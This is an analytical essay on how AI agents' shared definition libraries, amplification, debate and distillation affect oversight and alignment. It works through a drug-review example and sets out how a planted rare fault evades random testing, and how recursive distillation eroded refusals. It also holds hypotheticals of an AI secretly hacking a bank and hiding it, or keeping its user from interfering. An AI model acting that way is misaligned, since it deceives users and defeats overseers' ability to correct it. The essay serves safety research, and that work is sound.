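Editors can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it to a few users first. If a hundred reviews start each week and only five get the new version, a fault in it reaches five reviews before anyone looks at the results. Each of those five should use the new version throughout, because giving it to 5% of calls instead would mix versions within each review's tree of calls.

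An average score is a poor basis for deciding whether to extend the release. If a new version fixes 30 cases and breaks 20, the average rises, but the 20 may be reason enough to reject it. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that improves an AI agent one release candidate at a time. The system runs the old and new versions on the same cases and lists those that newly fail separately from those that newly pass. It discards a candidate that breaks too much or whose fixes have little to do with the problem it targeted. On one set of programming tasks, the share that the agent solved rose from 11% to 22%.

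This comparison needs reliable test answers. If someone wrote those answers using the old definition of "confirmed", a corrected definition would seem wrong in every case that involves copies, and the system would discard it.

Editors also need to be able to restore an earlier version of an entry. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release test with three outcomes: promote, hold or roll back. Rolling back requires a record of which version replaced which, as the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) notes. After a rollback, editors still have to trace the results that used the bad version.

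### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a fault shows up in a fraction f of an entry's uses. If editors test m randomly chosen uses, the chance that they never see the fault is

(1 − f)^m

For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to be 5% or less, which takes about 3/f tests.

| Share of uses in which the fault shows | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
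| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The formula assumes that testers recognise every wrong answer. If they overlook half of the wrong answers, they need about 6,000 tests to find a one-in-a-thousand fault. If they judge the answers by the entry they are testing, they may overlook all of them, and then no number of tests is enough. The tests also have to resemble real uses, because a definition that works only on a cleaned list will pass every test that uses the cleaned list.

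A manipulator can confine a fault to the few claims that matter to them. If the altered definition gives wrong answers on ten claims in ten million, random testing needs about three million tests to be likely to find one. The chance of finding a fault this way depends on how often it occurs, regardless of how much harm it does.

Testers need fewer tests if they can guess where a fault is. Suppose a fault affects one claim in a thousand, and all the affected claims concern drugs whose makers have asked for changes to the library. If such drugs account for 1% of claims, the fault affects one in ten claims in that group, so 29 random tests there have about a 95% chance of finding it.

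Another option is to run the old and new wordings on every stored claim and inspect the claims whose answers change. The manufacturer in the drug review could defeat this check by first getting "data" changed to "author" and later publishing its trial under two sets of names. No stored answer would change when the edit was made, so reviewers would have to invent the case by asking how someone could exploit the new wording.

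### Maintaining agents' skill libraries

Defects build up in a library that nobody maintains, a problem Song, Pu and Zhao (2026) call "skill technical debt" in *SkillOps*. Their program looks for duplicates, missing checks, mismatched inputs and outputs, and skills that often fail. It then merges, repairs or retires skills, or adds the missing parts. On simulated household chores, an agent built around the system completed 79.5% of tasks with library maintenance and 71.9% without it. Adding maintenance to seven other agents raised their success rates by only 0 to 2.9 percentage points, so the benefit depends a good deal on the agent. Many of the defects in the larger test libraries were artificial.

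This type of maintenance would probably leave the drug review's faulty definition in place. SkillOps rates a skill partly by how often recent tasks used it successfully, and a call that wrongly returns "confirmed" looks successful because nobody has the right answer to compare it with.

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, present SkillGuard, a program for detecting outdated entries. It finds the software versions, web addresses and settings mentioned in a skill, works out which ones the skill relies on, and checks only those against current conditions. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, while simpler probes that checked every mention had a false-alarm rate of 40%. By much the same arithmetic as above, 599 clean results are compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%.

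The comparison with the simpler probes is not fully direct. The probes found 30% of the real changes, and only 60% of their alarms were correct. These rates would be inconsistent if the probes had run on all 599 controls and the benchmark's 281 real changes, so the 40% must come from a different set of cases.

SkillGuard also misses many changes. It found 76% of known changes with the best of five language models and 24% with the worst. In a scan of 49 real skills, it flagged 12 of the 22 that the researchers had confirmed as outdated, plus two others that they later judged outdated. A concept library could use the same method if its entries list their conditions, which the Ariane software did not do. A program could check when librarians last cleared the list of sources, but it would not detect a definition that was wrong from the start.

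*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines automatic updates with an archive. Each skill is a small program that determines when to intervene, then changes the agent's next action or adds a warning. The system runs only the newest version of each skill but keeps the old ones so that people can replay earlier runs. A new skill must run without errors in sample situations and receive a high enough rating from a "teacher" model. The table shows how much these two checks affected results on web-search questions.

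| How the library changed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No new skills | 59.3% |
| New skills had to pass both checks | 60.3% |
| New skills had only to run without errors | 48.8% |
| New skills had only to satisfy the teacher | 47.2% |
| New skills faced no check | 36.3% |

The one-point gain from adding skills carefully could easily be chance, since there were only 600 questions, but the losses from weaker checks are much too large to be chance. In this system, leaving the library unchanged was far safer than revising it with weak checks.

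### Testing a fact before storing it

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, tested a check on claims before an agent stores them in its memory. The system prompts a language model five times to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the available context supports a claim. It stores the claim if the average rating is at least 0.7. Half of the claims in each test were false.

| | LoCoMo conversations | MSC conversations | Synthetic texts |
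|---|---|---|---|
| False share of stored facts without the check | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| False share with the check | 34.1% | 36.7% | 1.2% |
| Correct facts rejected | 42% | 7% | 0% |

These rates imply that the check stopped 35 of 50 false facts in the first set of conversations and 19 of 41 in the second. Zhang and Li regard the synthetic result as an upper bound because those texts were short and clear. The results on conversations are probably favourable too, since the researchers had already put the correct version of each fact in memory, where the check could find it. Asking ten times instead of once improved accuracy on the synthetic texts by at most two percentage points, as one would expect if a model tends to repeat its own mistakes.

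The check tests whether the context supports a fact, so it would accept a false statement copied accurately from that context. A definition may have no source. The agency could compare its proposed definition of "confirmed" with Cochrane's rule about repeat reports and would then probably reject the definition, but someone would first have to know that this was the right rule to use.

### Two definitions of one concept

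Two people could define "confirmed" separately. The system would then run some checks under both definitions and send any conflicting results to a reviewer. This can expose a wrong definition even when every call applies it the same way.

Suppose 40% of claims rest on copies, as in the 25-call review, and calls make errors at the rates used in the voting example. The two answers then differ on about 2% of claims if both definitions are sound, because of these errors alone, and on about 37% if one definition is faulty. A sample of 100 claims is enough to tell these cases apart, so the system doesn't need to run every check twice. If the faulty definition affects only one claim in a thousand, the sample must be about 3,000, and reviewers have to separate the three or so disagreements it causes from dozens caused by call errors.

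The method fails when both writers make the same mistake. Suppose each definition has a 1% chance of being faulty, and when the first is faulty, the second has the same fault 30% of the time. The second definition then exposes 70% of the first one's faults. If the writers' faults were independent, it would expose at least 99%. The missile programs showed that separate writers do make the same mistakes. It might help to ask the writers to use different methods, such as having one compare authors and the other compare trial registration numbers.

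Comparing the answers from two definitions of a concept requires a second writer, extra calls and reviewers' time. If the answers differ on 2% of a thousand claims and each difference takes ten minutes to settle, reviewers will spend more than three hours on them, even when both definitions are sound. Sound definitions may give different answers because one is stricter, and then somebody has to choose between them.

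Gao and colleagues ran into this problem on a small scale when two of them separately sorted 285 skills into categories. Their agreement was 0.68 at first and 0.85 after a second round to resolve differences, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such discussions can make definitions clearer, but they also make the two readers less independent. Routine maintenance can also remove the diversity, because a program like SkillOps might merge the two definitions as duplicates.

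A second definition is probably not worth writing for most entries, but it makes more sense for the few that thousands of calls rely on and whose errors would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Who can review an entry that nobody fully understands?

Most of these checks need somebody who can tell a good answer from a bad one. For *SKILLLENS*, Yan, Lian and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who maintain agents' skills. To judge a revision, the interviewees had to compare the wordings, the affected cases and the agent's steps, because a change that repairs one case can break another. Yan and colleagues built a tool that brings this evidence together, and it was easier to use than a baseline system in a study with 20 participants. Even with such a tool, a reviewer who doesn't know the right answer in a case can't say which version got it right.

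Suppose the drug review needs a definition of "adequate evidence of liver safety" that draws on liver medicine, statistics and trial databases, and nobody knows all three subjects well. Three specialists could each approve one part, but they might miss a fault in how the parts fit together, like the conflict between the glossary and the comparison function in the missile experiment, so they would also need to work through some cases together.

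Reviewers can sometimes judge an entry by its results without following all its reasoning. They could test the definition on older drugs whose effects on the liver are now well known. This would expose common faults but few deliberately planted ones. It also assumes that new drugs resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. The Ariane engineers made a similar assumption about a new rocket and its predecessor.

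Short reasoning calls could also review the entry piece by piece, or two AI systems could debate it. But the reviewing calls need definitions too, and if they look up the entry under review, they will tend to approve it. To avoid this, the library could order its entries and let reviewers use only those that come before the one under review. A mistake in an early entry could then distort the review of every later entry, so people should check the first entries most thoroughly.

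Some entries may still be impossible to check by any of these methods. The library can record which parts someone has checked, and how, and mark the rest as provisional. Before accepting a verdict of "safe" that rests on a provisional definition, the agency could require evidence that doesn't depend on that definition, such as hospital records of liver damage.

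## What a shared library does to the claim that amplification preserves alignment

Reviewers will not catch every faulty entry, so the case for amplification has to hold even when the calls use some bad definitions. That case has three premises:

- Each call is well-intentioned, meaning that it tries to do what the overseer wants.
- Combining well-intentioned calls produces a well-intentioned system.
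- Distilling that system produces a well-intentioned model.

If all three premises hold, repeating the process should lead from a trustworthy person to a far more capable system that is still trustworthy. A shared library does little damage to the premise about individual calls, because a wrong definition doesn't change a call's goal. It threatens the premise about combining calls more, because the combined system now relies on a text that none of the calls wrote or can correct. Distillation can then make the damage hard to undo.

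Nobody in the debate thinks that combining well-intentioned agents automatically preserves their good intentions. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, imagines good people who each carry out a few steps of a computer program by hand. Their goodness doesn't affect what the program does, because none of them knows what it is for. Christiano replied that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation. His plan is to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. On this view, a wrong definition can make a system worse at its job without giving it bad aims.

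### Reliability amplification

In 2016 Christiano pointed out that combining calls carelessly makes failure more likely. If each of ten calls fails 1% of the time and any failure spoils the result, the result is bad almost 10% of the time. Reliability amplification is meant to bring that rate back down between rounds.

It starts with a policy, or way of choosing actions, that is ε-close to a benign one. Roughly, running the policy produces an aligned agent with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. The system runs the policy three times. The three agents talk, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal it approves of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

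| Adversarial agents | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1 − ε)³ | Good |
| One | 3ε(1 − ε)² | Depends on whether the other two recognise a good proposal |
| Two or three | 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ | Bad |

Let d be the chance that a lone adversary's proposal wins. When ε is small, the failure rate is about

3εd + 3ε²

If the aligned agents can't tell good proposals from bad ones, d is one-third and voting doesn't lower the rate. If they always can, d is zero and the rate falls to about 3ε², which is Christiano's best case, O(ε²). With ε at 1%, the rate would be about 0.03%.

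The ε² term assumes that the agents fail independently. As in the earlier voting examples, agents that share an entry can't bring the failure rate much below the chance that the entry is faulty. *Universality and security amplification*, also by Christiano, makes a similar distinction. A group can handle a member who feels an urge to destroy the world one day in a million, since the other members will probably be fine that day. But if a clever argument persuades one person to sabotage the work, it will also persuade ten copies of that person.

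A commenter on the 2016 proposal noticed that voting makes failure more likely on any question where most copies fail, as with the faulty entry in the drug review. The commenter then recognised that this was a separate problem, security amplification.

One advantage of a shared library is that the risk from faulty entries grows with the number of entries rather than the number of calls, because sharing concentrates errors, as in the 50-step calculation. If each round adds ten entries and each has a 1% chance of being faulty, there is a 63% chance of at least one fault after ten rounds.

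Sharing definitions may help the vote. Christiano considered a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, from which agents choose at random. If honest agents can't agree on which good answer to support, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. Shared definitions would make agreement easier. The scheme therefore needs agents that understand each other well but fail for unrelated reasons, and a shared library makes it harder to have both.

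### Security amplification and small pieces

Security amplification aims to make it harder to find inputs that mislead most copies of a worker. Christiano proposed doing this through meta-execution, in which no worker sees a whole input. Suppose a worker fails badly when it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". The system could give each word to a different copy of the worker and have other copies question them about the words. The system might then work out what the phrase means without any copy reading it whole.

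*Universality and security amplification* gives this hope a rough mathematical form. Imagine someone who picks questions at random, half the time by taking a subquestion of another random question. If µ(Q) is the probability of picking question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

so common questions have low complexity. The group keeps splitting a question until the pieces are too simple to split further. If the simplest question that can corrupt a worker is more complex than those pieces, every piece is safe. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack, and quite unsafe assuming it for 10³⁰.

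This argument doesn't apply well to a widely used definition, because asking for the definition is among the simplest questions a call can ask. Suppose one random question in a thousand has "What counts as independently confirmed?" among its 16 subquestions. By Christiano's formula, someone picking at random would ask it, on average, at least once in 32,000 tries. If the library's answer is wrong, splitting questions into smaller pieces does not help, since this one is already small. A bad definition of "confirmed" is milder than the attacks Christiano had in mind, which make workers stop cooperating, but it misleads nearly everyone who asks. Testers who tried 10⁸ random questions would come across it about 3,000 times, but they would still have to notice that a sensible-looking answer was wrong.

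Christiano also worried about arguments that convince people without good reason. Workers could guard against them by checking an argument's steps and then checking the checks. The checks fail if the argument still looks convincing at every level, though he found it hard to think of a plausible example. A faulty definition in the shared library comes close to being one, because reviewers at every level look up the same entry.

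Christiano later added a note that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution alone clearly couldn't work. A commenter elsewhere was doubtful because a useful system of this kind can probably run any program, so a malicious input might make the whole system carry out harmful computations without corrupting any one worker. Hackers similarly take over a program by stringing together pieces of its own code, and an attacker might do the same with sound library entries without changing any of them. Saunders added that workers who see less may also be worse at noticing such an input, so the system could lose as much security overall as it gains for each worker.

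### Who has to foresee the problems?

If working on small pieces does not make the workers safe, their instructions have to be good. Saunders thought the safety of HCH might come largely from the team that writes the manual, tests it and monitors the people who use it.

A commenter replied that this gives up one of the approach's attractions. Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher, had liked Christiano's approach because it aims to learn how people reason, so researchers would not have to find and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before building the system. It seems that a team writing a manual for all reasoning would have to do that work first.

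Saunders partly agreed. Workers can correct some mistakes in the instructions, but not many if each sees very little. But a team can make a large table safer by adding to it, for instance with a thousand questions that test whether something has gone wrong. Saunders concluded that the task might be easier than designing a provably reliable reasoner from scratch, but would still be tricky.

The commenter's objection seems right about a manual that nobody can change after the work starts. A team that can revise its manual needs less foresight, because it can correct a fault when someone finds it, as long as the damage done by then is reversible. Extra test questions help only with problems that someone has thought of.

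### What people know but cannot write down

Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, argued that short calls lose knowledge that no manual can replace. For example, a bilingual person can translate a sentence without being able to explain how. The skill works only on whole sentences, so a tree that gives each worker a word or two can't use it.

Christiano accepts this in *Universality and security amplification* and would split the task anyway. After enough splitting, the system might have no knowledge of French and need to rely on advice such as "consult a dictionary". Christiano calls the result an "impoverished overseer", who can answer only the billion most common questions. A dictionary is a concept library, so under this plan the system depends more on shared texts as the pieces of the task get smaller.

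Dai thought the same loss would affect corrigibility, which here means helping users while leaving them in control. People who help in this way rely on a great deal of unspoken knowledge about what others mean and want. A reader with a shallow grasp of a language often misses ambiguity, and the impoverished overseer would likewise take requests too literally without realising it. Christiano hoped the system could learn what it lacked from outside sources, including people. Dai replied that long exchanges might corrupt the people consulted, while short ones would leave out much of what the system needed.

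They also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Dai imagined an AI system that is told to make money and secretly hacks a bank because it does not know that its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the system hid the hack to prevent the user from correcting it. Dai later acknowledged misunderstanding what Christiano meant by corrigibility, and Christiano called the original objection reasonable but not decisive.

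In an exchange with another critic, Christiano argued that most errors by the human in HCH don't add up to large-scale pursuit of a harmful goal. Some errors will be systematic, but developers can monitor for those, coach the workers and discuss difficult cases with them. This argument is fairly convincing for an entry like "confirmed", because even if a thousand calls miscount sources in the same way, the goal of each call stays the same. It is less convincing for entries that specify the goal.

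### Faults that redirect well-meant work

Suppose the drug agency's library defines harm as "an effect that a patient reports within 30 days". A call that is trying to protect patients by finding the least harmful dose might choose one that damages the liver in the sixth week, because that damage falls outside the definition.

| Entry | Faulty definition | What well-meaning calls may do |
|---|---|---|
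| Confirmed | Two sources with no author in common state it | Accept copied evidence and overrate the drug's safety |
| Harm | An effect that a patient reports within 30 days | Prefer doses that cause damage later |
| Consent | The patient has not objected | Enrol people in a trial without asking them |

These faults also affect how the system responds to bad news. If a hospital reports liver damage in the sixth week, calls with the wrong definition of "confirmed" have a reason to doubt their verdict, because they still count liver damage as harm. Calls with the wrong definition of "harm" have no such reason. People and language models have their own ideas of harm and might object to a definition this crude, but they could easily accept one that is more subtly wrong, especially if their instructions tell them to use the agency's definitions.

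In one of Christiano's examples, the wording of a procedure causes the trouble. The system asks what the user wants and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks what behaviour is best according to those values. The system is now pursuing a description that may be wrong, though both questions sound harmless, and the best way to pursue it may be to keep the user from interfering. In the discussion with Dai, Christiano suggested asking instead what the system should do given its best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to check the guess. If a library supplied this procedure to every call, a small change in wording could determine whether the user stayed in control.

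A fault's type is a poor guide to how much damage it does. A wrong verdict on a popular drug could injure far more people than a bad definition of consent in one small trial. Under Christiano's definition, an aligned system can still make catastrophic mistakes. Amplification could therefore preserve alignment in the drug review even if patients were seriously harmed as a result.

### A faulty entry after two rounds of distillation

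The definition of "confirmed" might pass through two rounds of training like this:

1. In round one, calls look up the faulty entry and accept copied claims about many drugs.
2. Developers train a model, A₁, to give the same answers without the library.
3. An editor finds the fault and corrects the entry.
4. In round two, a person compares five drugs and asks A₁ whether each liver claim has independent support. A₁ answers as it learned to in round one, and nobody opens the corrected entry.
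5. Developers train A₂ on the resulting comparisons.

The fault is now in the weights of both models, so editing the library can't remove it. A dependency record for round two would list the calls to A₁ but not the entry. To retract the definition properly, the developers would have to rerun the affected calls from round one and train both models again.

Rechecking only some of the answers would reduce errors slowly. Suppose A₁ wrongly answers 90% of questions about copied claims, and in each later round people use the corrected entry to answer a tenth of those questions again, making mistakes 1% of the time. If each new model copies its training answers exactly, the error rate falls to 81% after one round and 73% after two, and takes seven rounds to halve.

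Distillation may not copy every fault. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) gives examples in which a small model has to recall numbers from tables and combine them. Training that penalised answers the teacher would be unlikely to give taught the model the step-by-step method, but it still recalled most of the numbers wrongly. Training that penalised the model for missing answers the teacher would give taught it the numbers, but it did the steps of an unfamiliar type of problem in the wrong order. "Compare the lists of authors" is more like a method than a number, so it might well survive training that loses facts.

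The student can also lose safeguards that the teacher had. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns that copying the answers of a system that looks up evidence does not guarantee that the student will cite sources or recognise when the evidence is insufficient. A distilled drug reviewer might reproduce the verdicts but lose the ability to answer "rule does not apply". *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models that learned from a reasoning model leaked less private information than ordinary instruction-trained models, but had a higher rate of stereotyping on benign prompts (10.5%, compared with 4.9%).

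Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) challenge the premise about distillation more directly in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They trained each model to respond as it would if it saw an extra piece of text, then repeated the process with the updated model as the teacher. The training questions were 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely. When the extra text was just "Excellent", the share of harmful requests that one model complied with on a separate test rose from 31% to 97%, and another model's share rose from 26% to 94%. "I like Owls" had a similar effect, but "Do not help with my request" did not.

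In this experiment, as in the drug review, the teacher sees a text that the student never sees. Adding "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to a request did not make the original models more compliant, so a test of the text in ordinary use would have found nothing wrong. An entry could in principle pass every test in the library and still do harm through training. But the experiment had no human overseer, no tree of calls and no library. The reported scores come from the stage of training at which the models complied most, and randomly chosen harmless questions did not produce the effect. The experiment shows that repeated distillation can erode safe behaviour, but it does not show that amplification would.

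### What debate assumes about its judge

Debate also depends on the quality of human answers to small questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), lists "good human input" and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate conditions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved their guarantee for prover-estimator debate by treating the human judge's answers to the smallest questions as true, so a conclusion is "correct" if it follows from those answers. If the judge uses the faulty definition and accepts two copies as confirmation, "confirmed" is correct under the theorem, and an honest debater wins by saying so.

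The theorem allows for some other errors. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. In the paper's example, two-thirds of studies find a drug effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be flawed to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. The errors need not be independent, so the definition covers studies that fail together. But it protects against wrong estimates of what the judge would say, not against mistakes by the judge.

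An earlier version of the paper defined stability using the wrong type of probability, and this one mistake made its main theorem fail. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) tries to relax the assumption about the judge. It supposes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. The debater who attacks a claim may overrule up to that fraction of the judge's answers, so the other debater can win only with an argument that holds whichever answers are overruled.

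It is hard to decide which questions to count. People may be wrong on very few of the questions they normally meet, but a debate could concentrate on exactly those. In the 25-call drug review, the faulty entry makes eight of the 20 answers at the bottom of the tree (40%) wrong, even if questions about confirmation are rare in ordinary life. An attacker who could overrule that share of the answers would defeat almost any argument. A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little. This sets ε by what the system can tolerate, which may be well below the rate at which people are wrong.

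### Correlated errors in automated alignment research

Some AI developers hope AI agents will do much of the research needed to make later AI systems safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan in which each generation of agents helps to assess the next. Like repeated amplification, the plan depends on each trusted system producing another. The team, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, asks what could go wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

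One danger is a shared measure of success. Agents will eventually design their own tests of whether a model is aligned, and a flawed test would act like a faulty library entry that also defines the aim of the work. It would affect all later research that tries to improve the score.

Shared assumptions are another danger. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, they are much weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose a dangerous model would pass each test 30% of the time. If the tests were independent, it would pass all ten about six times in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and a dangerous model would pass every test if it is, the model would pass all ten at least 10% of the time.

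A dependency record would help if the papers named the theory. It would be less useful for other causes of dependence that Bowkis and colleagues list, such as agents with the same weights and training data, or human reviewers with the same biases. They also point out that a group of papers can be dependent even if no two of them are, so comparing papers in pairs may miss the dependence.

Scientists have often corrected shared mistakes through further experiments, as physicists did when they gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether". Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety research can rely on this, because developers might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. They mainly argue about a future plan, so they do not establish how common such mistakes would be. But they point out that existing oversight methods, including amplification and debate,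 have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are correlated.

One suggestion is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can examine closely. Reviewers would have fewer connections to trace, but an assumption behind all the original research could easily carry over into the new studies.
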